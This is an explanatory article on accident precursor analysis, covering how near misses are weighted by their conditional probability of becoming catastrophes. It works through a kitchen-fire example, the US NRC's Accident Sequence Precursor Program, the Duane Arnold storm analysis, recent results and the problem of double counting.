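# Weighting near misses by how likely they were to become catastrophes

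## Precursor events and why they are weighted

An accident precursor is an event or condition that formed a recognisable part of the path to a severe accident but did not end in one. For example, a reactor loses its outside power supply but its emergency generators start, or a pilot corrects a faulty control system that would have flown the aircraft into the ground. Safety bodies in many industries collect such events, and a few also give each event a weight, a number that expresses how likely it was to end in the severe outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates its weights from models of reactors, while aviation bodies mostly judge theirs from the defences that remained. A regulator could in principle weight near misses involving AI systems too.

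Analysts weight near misses because severe accidents are too rare to show whether safety is getting better or worse. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, put the world's experience at about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If core damage happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.15 accidents on average over that period, and the chance of seeing none would be 86%. If the reactors were ten times more dangerous, the chance of seeing none would still be 22%. The actual record includes five damaged cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That gives a rate of about 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10. This rate doesn't describe any particular plant or the present day. A regulator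 overseeing 100 reactors with a true rate of 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years would wait a century, on average, for one accident.

Precursors are far more plentiful than accidents. The handbook for American analysts, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), draws on more than 900 of them since 1969. Changes in their number or severity can reveal a trend that "sparse or nonexistent accident data" would hide, according to the National Academy of Engineering's cross-industry report, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The report also notes that near misses preceded the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and the explosion at the Morton Salt chemical plant, and that some of them contained pieces of the eventual accident. Precursor data can also help statisticians estimate how often accidents happen when few have occurred, as Bier and Yi noted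 in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (1995), which tested several precursor-based estimators by simulation.

### The terms, in a kitchen

A cook leaves a pan of oil on a lit hob and goes into another room, and the oil catches fire. The house has a smoke alarm, which should bring the cook back in time to smother the flames, and a sprinkler in the kitchen ceiling in case it does not.

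The *end state* is the severe outcome that the probability refers to, here the house burning down. A *barrier* is any equipment, procedure, warning or human action that can stop an event from growing into the end state. The pan fire is an *initiating event*, a disturbance that requires the barriers to work. If the alarm's battery is flat for a month and no fire breaks out, that month is a *degraded condition*, a period in which a barrier was weakened or unavailable but no event required it to work.

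A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both a near miss and a hidden fault like the flat battery count as precursors once somebody ties them to a named severe accident, though nobody in the house would think of the battery as a near miss. Usage varies, however. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) reserves "near miss" for a sequence that was one event short of an accident, and so treats it as an especially severe precursor.

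### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the alarm fails to bring the cook back in one fire out of ten, and that the sprinkler then fails one time in twenty.

| Smoke alarm | Sprinkler | Result | Probability, given a pan fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.9) | Not needed | Cook smothers the fire | 0.9 |
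| Fails (0.1) | Works (0.95) | Wet, scorched kitchen | 0.095 |
| Fails (0.1) | Fails (0.05) | House burns down | 0.005 |

Multiplying along the bottom branch gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the conditional probability of losing the house, given a pan fire, is one in 200. Now suppose the alarm has failed and the sprinkler has put the fire out. The sprinkler was the only barrier left between the fire and the loss of the house, so the conditional probability is its failure rate, 0.05. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) likewise describes a precursor as an accident sequence cut short, with the conditional probability as an estimate of the defence that remained.

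For equipment, the probabilities at the branching points often come from fault trees. An analyst starts a fault tree with a failure and works backwards to what could cause it. The sprinkler fails if its supply valve is shut (say 0.03) or its head is stuck (0.02). Either fault is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities to get 0.05, which is close to exact when the probabilities are small. If two things must both go wrong, such as an alarm's mains power and its backup battery, the analyst multiplies instead. Full-size models use the same method but are much larger. Ayoub and colleagues' deliberately simplified model of one common type of reactor has 11 event trees, 77 fault trees and more than two million combinations of failures.

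Multiplying the probabilities along a branch is correct only if each one accounts for the failures before it. Suppose one alarm failure in ten has a cause that also disables the sprinkler, such as a decorator taping over both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Once the alarm has failed, the sprinkler's chance of failing rises from 0.05 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, which nearly triples the chance of losing the house. For duplicate equipment within one reactor safety system, Ayoub and colleagues assume that 2% to 20% of failures have a common cause; across different systems, they assume much smaller shares.

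A barrier's chance of failing when needed can differ from the share of time it is out of action, because disturbances need not arrive at typical moments. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric* (2021) argues that using that share as the chance of failure makes the estimated frequency of core damage too low.

For a degraded condition, the calculation must also include the chance of a fire, because none has happened. If pan fires break out once in ten years, the chance of one in a given month is about 1 in 120. With the alarm dead all month, the chance of losing the house is 1/120 × 0.05, or about 0.00042; in a normal month it is about 0.00004. The flat battery's weight is the difference, about 0.0004. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sorts reactor events into the same two types. In one of Ayoub and colleagues' worked examples, a degraded condition in which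 one of three backup feedwater pumps is out of action for a month adds about 3 in a million to the probability of core damage. In another, outside power is lost and one of two emergency generators also fails, which gives a core damage probability of about 1.3 in 1,000, more than 400 times as much.

### Adding the weights up

The case for weighting rests on a short piece of probability. Let *C* stand for a precursor, such as a pan fire. If every accident passes through one and only one precursor, then

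expected number of accidents = Σ Pr(*C*) × Pr(accident | *C*)

where the sum runs over all the precursors that might occur. Nobody knows Pr(*C*) exactly, but the record shows which precursors did occur. Adding up Pr(accident | *C*) for those alone gives an estimate of the same quantity. Wheatley and colleagues set out this argument for reactors, and divide the sum by the reactor-years of operation to get a rate.

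If a house has ten pan fires, each with a 0.005 chance of burning it down, it will survive all ten about 95 times in 100, and the accident record will then show zero. Adding up the fires' weights instead gives 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, the expected number of fires that destroy the house.

A plain count of events treats them all alike, so it can fall even as the risk of an accident rises. Suppose that in one year 1,000 events each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming an accident, and one event had a one-in-a-hundred chance. Weighted by probability, the thousand events add up to 0.001, while the single event adds 0.01, ten times as much. If the small events fell to 500 the following year and the serious ones rose to two, the count would fall by about half, from 1,001 to 502, but the weighted total would nearly double, from 0.011 to 0.0205.

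The sum depends on two conditions, and real programmes can break both. The first is that every accident must pass through a recorded precursor. Wheatley and colleagues express this by setting the probability of core damage without the precursor condition to zero. If a house can also burn down through an unlisted wiring fault, or if cooks don't report small fires, the total will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the total alone.

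The other condition is that no path may count twice, which is easy to violate without noticing. If 1,000 pan fires follow the tree exactly, the alarm works in 900. In 95 the alarm fails but the sprinkler works, and in the remaining five both fail and the house burns down. Scoring every fire at 0.005 gives the correct total of 5. Scoring only the 100 fires in which the alarm failed, at 0.05 each, also gives 5. But an analyst who scores each fire by how far it got will give 0.005 to the 900, 0.05 to the 95 and 1 to the five, for a total of 14.25. Each score is defensible on its own, but the total is almost three times the correct figure. Wheatley and colleagues raise this problem over Three Mile Island, to which an NRC report assigns a probability of 1. They point out that the relief valve that stuck open there could have closed, so the same circumstances would not end in core damage every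 time, and entering the event at 1 inflates the sum.

### What is the probability of?

The probability that the house burned down is zero given everything that happened that evening, because the sprinkler worked and the house is still standing. If we know only that people cook there, the probability is just the background risk of living in the house. All of these weights, such as the 0.05, are odd because they match neither probability.

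The probability that a near miss would have become a catastrophe depends on which facts are held fixed and which are left to chance, so the same event can have several probabilities. For example, if a sprinkler puts out a house fire after the alarm fails, we can hold the fire and the failed alarm fixed and leave only the sprinkler to chance. The probability is then 0.05, meaning that one in twenty such fires would destroy the house. If only the fire is held fixed, the probability is 0.005. If the fixed facts include that the alarm failed because a decorator had taped over it, the probability rises above 0.05, since the decorator may have covered the sprinkler too. A definition in the National Academy of Engineering volume calls an event a precursor if slightly different conditions would have led to serious harm. This leaves open which facts to hold fixed, because that depends on what counts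 as slight.

The NRC uses a rule that its handbook calls the "Failure Memory Approach." In the calculation, whatever failed in the real event stays failed, and whatever worked, or was never called on, may still fail with its usual probability. Under the handbook, if an operator shuts down a pump with an oil leak before the leak can wreck it, the analyst still includes the chance that the operator would have arrived too late. If one of several identical generators fails, and tests straight afterwards show that the others are sound, the analyst does not lower the estimated chance of a shared failure. Shared failures are so uncommon that the tests would nearly always come out well, and accepting them as proof would erase a small risk that may matter a great deal.

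The asymmetry is needed because holding the successes fixed as well as the failures would reduce every weight to zero. However, it gives skill no more credit than luck. The Fukushima Daini plant, a neighbour of Daiichi, was hit by the same earthquake and tsunami in 2011 but kept one of its four outside power lines. Wheatley and colleagues credit its escape to that line and to outstanding work by the operators. In *The fair reward problem*, Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) ask whether Daini was better than its neighbour or, to some extent, more fortunate. That question cannot be answered from a weight that uses average failure rates for the operators' actions. The rule also scores each event by the failures it actually reached, as the analyst with the total of 14.25 did. This is harmless when ranking events, but it makes the sum of their scores misleading.

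### Actual harm, potential harm and closeness

People who grade incidents often confuse three quantities, even though an incident can be high on one and low on another. Actual harm is the damage done. Potential harm is the damage the event would have done if nothing had stopped it. Closeness is how likely the event was to cause that potential harm, which a conditional probability measures.

Sornette and colleagues regard Three Mile Island as a major accident, even though it released almost no radioactive material, because there was a significant chance of a large release. They make a similar point about the Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018. The same aircraft had reportedly suffered a similar malfunction the day before, and an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit corrected it. That earlier flight caused no harm, but it came about as close to catastrophe as a flight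 that lands safely can.

Potential harm can be the hardest of the three to pin down, because it depends on how widely the assessor looks. The magazine New Energy World gives an example from the specialist Gower-Jones, in which somebody has overridden the high-water sensor on an open town water tank. At worst, water runs down the sides of the tank into a drain. But if people at the site feel free to install unauthorised overrides, there may be others on equipment where an overflow would be dangerous. The habit of installing overrides may therefore deserve a high score even though the one on the tank deserves a score near zero, and an assessor cannot tell from the event report alone which to grade.

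Some schemes multiply how close an event came to catastrophe by the harm it could have caused, so a pan fire in a crowded block of flats ranks above the same fire in an empty cottage, even when the barriers are identical. If neither fire hurt anyone, a scale based on actual harm would rank both below a cook's burned hand from a hot pan.

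## Weights calculated from a model: the US nuclear programme

The NRC's weights measure only closeness. Each is a probability of core damage, so it would be the same for a reactor in open country as for one beside a city. The agency calculates the weights by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses a model that lists the ways a system can reach an end state and computes their probabilities from the failure rates of the system's parts. The event tree and fault tree for the kitchen together form a very small PRA.

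The programme grew out of a review of an early reactor PRA, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In 1978 a panel known as the Lewis Committee advised the NRC to apply the same kind of analysis to precursors as they occurred, with peer review. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a special inquiry concluded that the agency and the industry had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The programme published its first major report in 1982. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the programme's main aim was to estimate the risk from all the country's reactors over a period, rather than the risk from each plant.

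### From event report to weight

The ASP Program works from licensee event reports. Federal rules require a reactor's licensee, the company that runs it, to report certain shutdowns, failures of safety systems and other problems. In recent years the program has reviewed 100 to 200 of these reports a year.

Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, checks each report against a list of criteria. A report goes forward if the reactor shut down suddenly (a "trip") with complications, if the event was of a kind that can start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, or if a safety system lost its function. It also goes forward if the licensee's own estimate of the core damage probability reached one in a million, or if the reviewers judge from experience that the event could have damaged the core. This screening removes about 85% of reports.

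An NRC analyst reviews the rest. Many need no detailed modelling because the risk is too low to matter even under worst-case assumptions, such as that a weakened pump had failed completely for the longest possible time. The analyst rules out others after engineers have examined the equipment. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives an example from the Dresden plant, where staff found air in the pipework of an emergency injection system. A contractor later showed that the system would have worked anyway, so the event was not a precursor.

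The remaining events get a detailed analysis. The NRC has a separate PRA for each plant, which it calls a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model. The analyst compares the event with the model, adds anything relevant that the model lacks, and enters what failed. For the first run, the analyst assumes that the operators don't get any failed equipment working again. The analyst then decides which recoveries were realistic, gives each one a probability of failure, and checks the most likely accident sequences for mistakes. The analyst often finds at this stage that the model needs more detail, adds it, and runs the model again.

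A second analyst and the branch chief check every evaluation, even the short ones. If the weight is above the precursor threshold, the division's managers also review the evaluation, and the licensee then has 30 days to comment before the NRC finalizes the analysis. The licensee knows its plant better than the NRC does, but it also has an interest in a low weight.

### Two kinds of weight

The programme treats initiating events and degraded conditions differently, just as the pan fire and the flat battery needed different sums. If the reactor tripped, the analyst calculates a conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

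CCDP = Pr(core damage | the initiating event and the failures that occurred)

If equipment was out of order but no initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates an increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP):

ΔCDP = Pr(core damage during the period, with the fault) − Pr(core damage during the same period, without it)

When the probabilities are small, ΔCDP is close to the rise in yearly core damage frequency multiplied by the length of the period in years. If a reactor trips while equipment is already out of order, the analyst calculates both figures and uses the higher one.

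Here is an invented illustration. A faulty valve raises a reactor's core damage frequency by 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year (5 in 100,000), and the fault lasts for three months:

ΔCDP = 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵

That is 1 in 80,000. If a test had caught the fault after three weeks, the weight would have been about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The period starts when the equipment stopped being able to work, which may be long before anyone noticed. If a generator fails its monthly test and engineers conclude that it couldn't have worked since the previous test, the period is a month. Analysts count at most one year, though some faults last much longer. In fiscal years 2003 to 2012, 27% of precursors involved conditions that had existed for a decade or more, and 42% of those dated back to the plant's construction, according to the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*.

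The table shows how the NRC labels the results. The colours come from a separate scheme, the Significance Determination Process (SDP), which grades individual failings by licensees.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | SDP colour | ASP label |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) | Green | Not a precursor |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | White | Precursor |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yellow | Precursor |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Red | Important precursor |
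| 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) and above | Red | Significant precursor |

The faulty valve would therefore be a Yellow finding if the fault lasted three months and a White one if it lasted three weeks. The NRC calls events of 10⁻⁴ and above "important" because their weight generally exceeds the core damage probability that most plants' PRAs give for a whole year. It reports significant precursors to Congress. Some NRC documents define the colours by the rise in core damage frequency per year, which gives the same number if the analyst spreads the added risk over a year.

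A higher threshold can apply to reactor trips. Any trip puts some demand on the barriers, so even a trip in which everything works has a CCDP above zero. For each plant, the NRC calculates the CCDP of a trip with an unrecoverable loss of main feedwater (the normal supply of cooling water) and the CCDP of a trip with an unrecoverable loss of the condenser (the normal means of getting rid of heat). The plant's threshold for initiating events is the larger of the two, with a minimum of 10⁻⁶. Since 1988 this rule has kept uncomplicated trips off the list.

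The ASP Program uses an SDP result instead of doing its own analysis when the result covers the whole event. It normally does its own analysis if the reactor tripped, if the licensee was not at fault, or if several faults overlapped. In 2023, for example, a failed diesel generator affected both units at the Sequoyah plant. The NRC first issued a preliminary finding above Green, then concluded that no failing by the licensee had caused the breakdown, so there was nothing for the SDP to grade. The ASP analysis, which counts the outage regardless of fault, still gave weights of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one unit and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, as Hunter reports.

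### Failures, shared causes and overlaps

In the Failure Memory Approach, the analyst sets the probability of the initiating event and of each observed failure to 1, and the probability of every other initiating event to 0. The analyst leaves everything else in the model at its ordinary value, including the failure probabilities of equipment that worked.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reactor has two emergency diesel generators. Each fails 4% of the times the plant needs it, and 5% of those failures have a cause that also disables the other generator. If both fail, the other equipment and the crew still save the core 98% of the time. Now a storm cuts off outside power, generator A fails to start, and generator B runs until the power returns.

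| Step | Probability used |
|---|---|
| Plant loses outside power | 1 |
| Generator A fails | 1 |
| Generator B fails, given that A failed | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088 |
| Other equipment and crew fail to save the core | 0.02 |
| CCDP | 0.088 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0018 |

The CCDP of 1.8 × 10⁻³ makes this a significant precursor. If A had started normally, its failure probability in the calculation would have been 0.04 instead of 1, and the CCDP would have been about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or 25 times lower.

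More than half of the weight comes from the possibility of a shared cause. Without that possibility, B's chance of failing would be 0.04 and the CCDP would be 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the threshold for a significant precursor. The weight therefore depends on why A was unavailable. If A had been out of service for planned maintenance, the lower figure would be correct, because planned work on one generator is no reason to suspect the other.

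A real event at Catawba 2 in February 1996 was similar. A transformer shorted out during a storm and the reactor lost outside power. Both generators started, but the breaker connecting one of them to its safety equipment did not close, and operators took almost two and a half hours to close it. The NRC lists the event at 2 × 10⁻³.

Faults that overlap in time, which the NRC calls "windowed" events, can be far more dangerous than the same faults apart. Suppose one pump is out of order for three months and a second pump is out for another three, with the two periods overlapping by a month and a half. With invented figures, core damage frequency rises by 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year while only the first pump is out, by 8 × 10⁻⁶ while only the second is out, and by 2 × 10⁻⁴ while both are. Each of these stretches lasts an eighth of a year:

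ΔCDP = ⅛ × (4 × 10⁻⁶ + 8 × 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵

If scored separately, the two faults would get 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which add up to about a ninth of the true figure. The SDP normally scores faults separately unless a single failing by the licensee caused them all, so the ASP Program has to look for overlaps itself.

Analysts look for overlaps by searching the plant's other event reports, going back at most a year. The search can miss some, because licensees don't usually file a report when one of several duplicate trains of equipment fails. Inspection reports and conversations with the NRC's regional analysts reveal some of these failures. The plant's model already includes the time equipment is expected to spend in planned maintenance, so an analyst who enters a particular maintenance outage must avoid counting it twice.

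### The storm at Duane Arnold

The analysis of a storm in Iowa shows how much judgement goes into a calculated weight. On August 10, 2020, a derecho, a widespread and long-lived windstorm, hit the Duane Arnold plant. Gusts probably reached about 130 miles per hour and damaged all six of its outside power sources. A disturbance on the grid had already started both diesel generators, so they took over when outside power failed 14 minutes later. The reactor shut down, and a steam-driven pump kept the core covered with water. That evening debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer. Both generators ran throughout, and outside power returned after about 25 hours. NRC inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance.

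Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, calculated a CCDP of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the event, or about 1 in 1,250. Both generators had worked for a day, but the possibility that they could have failed contributes most to the result. In the most likely sequence, which contributes about 35% of the total, both generators fail, both steam-driven injection systems fail, and the operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. The plant was especially vulnerable to such sequences because it had only two safety-grade generators and no neighbouring reactor to draw power from.

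Hunter modelled the clogged strainer as failed, along with a fire pump that was in maintenance at the time. Because the outage was long, Hunter also assumed that outside power would not return within 12 hours. To estimate the chance that debris would clog the strainers of both generators, Hunter used figures for environmental events instead of the usual common-cause figures. Under these, 87.4% of clogging events affect one strainer and 12.6% affect both.

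Hunter also had to estimate probabilities for the crew's actions, such as the chance that operators would fail to bypass a clogged strainer in time. Hunter used a standard method that starts from a 0.01 chance of failing to diagnose the problem and a 0.001 chance of failing to carry out the fix. Because the crew had about an hour for a job that took 15 minutes, Hunter cut the diagnosis figure to a hundredth of its starting value, which brought the total to about 0.001.

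The NRC credits a crew's good performance mainly according to how much time the crew had, so crews with less time to spare get much less credit. In March 2010 an electrical fault at the H. B. Robinson plant started a fire and tripped the reactor, and the seals on its coolant pumps lost their cooling. In the NRC's models, a serious leak through those seals becomes much more likely within 13 minutes of losing cooling. The operators restored cooling at 13 minutes, but the NRC still gave this recovery a 0.8 chance of failing, which contributed to a CCDP of 4 × 10⁻⁴.

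At Duane Arnold, the largest uncertainty concerned FLEX equipment, portable generators and pumps that the plant kept for long power failures. Reliable failure rates for it did not yet exist. Preliminary industry data suggested that portable generators fail to start 3 to 10 times as often as permanent ones, so Hunter assumed that FLEX equipment was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. The chances of human error in using it were placeholder values that the model's developers considered reasonable. Hunter then tested how far the CCDP would move under other assumptions:

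| Assumption | CCDP |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No credit for FLEX equipment | 7.8 × 10⁻³ |
| FLEX equipment 10 times as likely to fail as permanent equipment | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Errors in using FLEX equipment five times as likely | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Errors in using FLEX equipment one-fifth as likely | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Power must return within 72 hours to save the core | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Generator with the bypassed strainer twice as likely to stop | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |

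Six of the nine alternatives that Hunter tested put the event above 10⁻³, which would have made it a significant precursor. Hunter also gives a 90% range of 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, but this reflects only uncertainty about the model's input values, not choices such as whether to count the FLEX equipment at all. The analysis is good evidence that the storm was far more dangerous than a typical precursor, but weak evidence about whether it belongs above 10⁻³.

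### The results for 2024 and 2025

Hunter counts 165 event reports for 2024. Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24 and found that nine were precursors. A tenth precursor, at Waterford, came from an inspection finding for which the licensee had filed no event report.

| Reactor | Event or condition | Duration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catawba 2 | Faulty ventilation control in a generator room | 274 days | White |
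| Browns Ferry 2 | Emergency injection system unavailable | 92 days | White |
| Susquehanna 1 | Emergency generator fault | 96 days | White |
| Susquehanna 2 | Same generator fault | 96 days | White |
| North Anna 2 | Emergency generator fault | 93 days | White |
| FitzPatrick | Oil leak on an emergency generator | 195 days | White |
| South Texas 2 | Reactor trip; two of three generators started | Initiating event | White |
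| South Texas 1 | Loss of outside power and reactor trip | Initiating event | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Waterford | Emergency generator failed a 24-hour test | 94 days | Above Green (preliminary) |
| South Texas 1 | Relief valve out of order | 1 year | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (preliminary) |

Six of the ten involve emergency generators or the systems that support them. The NRC counts by reactor, so one generator fault at Susquehanna counted as two precursors.

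Only two of the ten have a numerical weight. The other eight came from inspection findings, and for those the programme's official result is the SDP colour. The colours are enough to rank events roughly, but they make the weights hard to add up. A White finding can be anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, so the seven White findings together could total anywhere from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to almost 7 × 10⁻⁵.

One event left off the list had a higher weight than either of the two listed events with numerical weights. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire, the reactor tripped, and half of the plant's safety equipment lost outside power and ran on an emergency generator. The CCDP was 6 × 10⁻⁶. Waterford's threshold for initiating events is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the trip did not count as a precursor, while the loss of outside power at South Texas 1 did, at 4 × 10⁻⁶. Duane Arnold's threshold was only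 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of Waterford's. Plant-specific thresholds sensibly save analysts from studying routine trips, but they are highest at the plants where losing feedwater or the condenser is most dangerous. The list can therefore leave out riskier events at those plants while including milder ones elsewhere.

The programme can also assign a weight long before investigators determine why an event happened. The loss of power at South Texas 1 in July 2024 involved a fire in the switchyard, where the plant connects to the grid. According to the NRC's *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), inspectors completed a review of the probable causes on March 31, 2026, almost a year after the event's weight appeared in the annual report.

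The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. According to the NRC, no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in fiscal year 2025. Those criteria cover significant precursors, so there were no significant precursors that year.

### A decade's total

The ASP Program found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, compared with 157 in fiscal years 2003 to 2012. This was the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter finds no statistically significant trend in the overall rate of precursors within the latest decade. The rate fell at boiling-water reactors, the only subgroup with a trend. But generator failures have become more common recently, and the 16 such precursors in the past three years equal the programme's record, set in 1990 to 1992.

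After weighting, two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, and the other 72 account for 35%. On average, each of the two weighed as much as 67 of the others. Both were losses of outside power, and the Duane Arnold storm was one of them. Risk was less concentrated in the decade to 2019, when seven important precursors carried about 51% of it and 111 others carried 49%, according to the NRC. In both decades the total depended mainly on a few events, so one storm or one revised analysis can change it more than dozens of ordinary precursors.

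The NRC turns the weights into a yearly figure, the ASP index:

ASP index = sum of the year's CCDPs and ΔCDPs ÷ reactor-years of operation that year

The index counts a long-lasting fault in every year it existed, whereas individual analyses count no more than one year. If inspectors discover in 2011 a fault that has existed since 2007, with a ΔCDP of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the index adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ to each of the five years from 2007 to 2011, making 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in all. It counts the first and last years in full even if the fault was present for only part of them, which somewhat overstates the risk.

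The index for a past year can therefore rise when somebody finds an old fault, so the NRC warned in its report on fiscal years 2012 and 2013 that the index "cannot be used for direct trending purposes." Hunter still tests it for a trend over 2015 to 2024 and finds none (p = 0.7). The figures for recent years are the least settled because hidden faults have had less time to come to light. In an earlier report, the NRC found that the index had fallen over 20 years and attributed this largely to the absence of significant precursors since 2002 and the lack of high-risk, long-lasting faults in the most recent decade.

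From 2003 to 2012 the index averaged on the order of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, about the same as the core damage frequency estimated in the NRC's and the industry's PRAs. This agreement is some evidence that the weights are roughly consistent with the models, but it can't show that the models are right, because the weights come from the same kind of model. The NRC also cautions that it is difficult to derive a core damage frequency from the weights, partly because the index leaves out every event below the threshold.

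### Gaps in the coverage

A model can only be used to weight the accident paths it contains, and the NRC acknowledges that most of its SPAR models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. If a fault might matter more in a fire, the analyst consults the licensee's own risk studies or, if those aren't available, plant examinations from the mid-1990s. The analyst usually can't give an exact figure, but judges whether the missing hazard would push the event over the threshold.

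A model that omits fires can miss most of an event's weight. In October 2010 a failed valve at Browns Ferry 1 left part of a system for removing heat from the reactor unavailable. The NRC issued a Red finding with a weight of 7 × 10⁻⁴ and reports that accident sequences starting with a fire accounted for most of the risk.

Analysts have also included earthquakes in the weights of all degraded conditions since 2018, and high winds since 2020. The same fault can therefore get a higher weight today than it would have in 2015, even if the plant has not changed.

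The ASP Program does not analyse security events, and Idaho National Laboratory does not review reports of them. Hunter leaves out a White security finding that the NRC issued at the Millstone plant in 2024, because it did not raise the risk of core damage. The weights therefore cover accidents that begin with breakdowns, mistakes and natural hazards, and do not measure how close anyone came to causing core damage on purpose.

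The number of precursors also depends on how hard the NRC looks for them. Inspection findings above Green accounted for 51% of the precursors from 2015 to 2024, and eight of the ten in 2024. In March 2026 its commissioners voted for a leaner inspection programme. Together with other recent and proposed changes, it will cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance. Licensees will still have to file event reports, but the NRC could more easily miss a problem like the generator failure at Waterford, which reached the 2024 list through an inspection finding alone. If the count of precursors falls after 2026, the change in inspections could be a reason, as could safer plants.

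## Whether summed weights match the accident record

If the weights are sound, their total over many years should roughly match the number of accidents. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, made the first large-scale attempt to turn such a total into an accident rate. They screened about 19,400 event reports from American reactors for 1969 to 1979, examined 529 of them closely, classed 169 events as precursors and gave 52 of those a weight of at least 10⁻³. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

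The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put core melts at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, or 0.05 per 1,000. The new estimate was 34 to 90 times as high, although severe core damage is a wider category than a core melt. The two studies were much closer on the inputs to the calculation, and many of their figures for how often disturbances occur and safety systems fail agreed within a factor of 10. But errors multiply along an event tree, so three figures that are each three times too high make the result 27 times too high.

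The Three Mile Island accident accounted for about half of the estimate. In the study's preface, Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the work, asked whether anyone could say if an accident of that type was to be expected once every 4 years or once every 100. Cottrell also mentioned a rough calculation suggesting the estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

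### The industry's objections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry set up, concluded in September 1982 that the estimate was 30 times too high. INPO argued that the event trees did not match the plants' real equipment and made too little allowance for operators improvising, and that some of the events did not belong on the list. Minogue, then the NRC's director of research, summarised the dispute in *Interim Research Information Letter 136, Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (1983).

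However, part of the factor of 30 came from different arithmetic. INPO counted reactor-years into 1982 but added no precursors from the later years, which lowered its rate. It also credited the safety improvements that followed Three Mile Island. Including them makes sense in a forecast for the 1980s but doesn't show that the estimate for the 1970s was wrong. After considering INPO's review and several others, the contractors lowered their estimate by only about a quarter, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

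The PRAs published by then averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. Minogue considered the two results compatible if one left out the three worst events (Three Mile Island, the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco), assuming the industry had fixed the problems behind them. This is a generous test, because a PRA is most likely to miss rare, severe surprises.

Minogue trusted the ranking of the 52 events much more than the accident rate, and called the rate the programme's least reliable result. The further an analyst goes along an event tree, the more the figures depend on extrapolation rather than observation. Data were thin even near the start of the tree, where the failure probability for auxiliary feedwater (the backup water supply that removes heat after a shutdown) was based on only eight events.

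### Counting the same risk twice

The estimate divides the sum of the weights by the reactor-years, so anything that inflates the sum inflates the rate. Double counting does this when the events being scored also supply the model's failure rates, as they partly did in the 1982 study. Suppose there are *N* initiating events, a barrier fails in *k* of them, and the next barrier fails with probability *q*. The expected number of accidents is *kq*. But an analyst who scores every event gives *q* to each of the *k* failures, and gives (*k*/*N*) × *q* to each of the *N* − *k* events in which the barrier worked:

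sum = *kq* + (*N* − *k*) × (*k*/*N*) × *q* = *kq* × (2 − *k*/*N*)

Adding the failures to the weighted successes gives almost twice the correct total when failures are rare, because each failure counts once as an event and again in the failure rate used to weight the successes.

The excess grows with the number of barriers. If an accident requires *m* barriers to fail one after another, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and the analyst scores each event by how far it got and each accident at 1, then

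expected sum = expected accidents × (*m* + 1 − Σ*p*)

With the kitchen's two barriers, the summed weights come to 14.25 house fires, which is 2.85 times the 5 expected. With five very reliable barriers, the sum would be almost 6 times the expected number. The NRC's thresholds happen to remove some of this excess because they exclude reactor trips in which every barrier worked.

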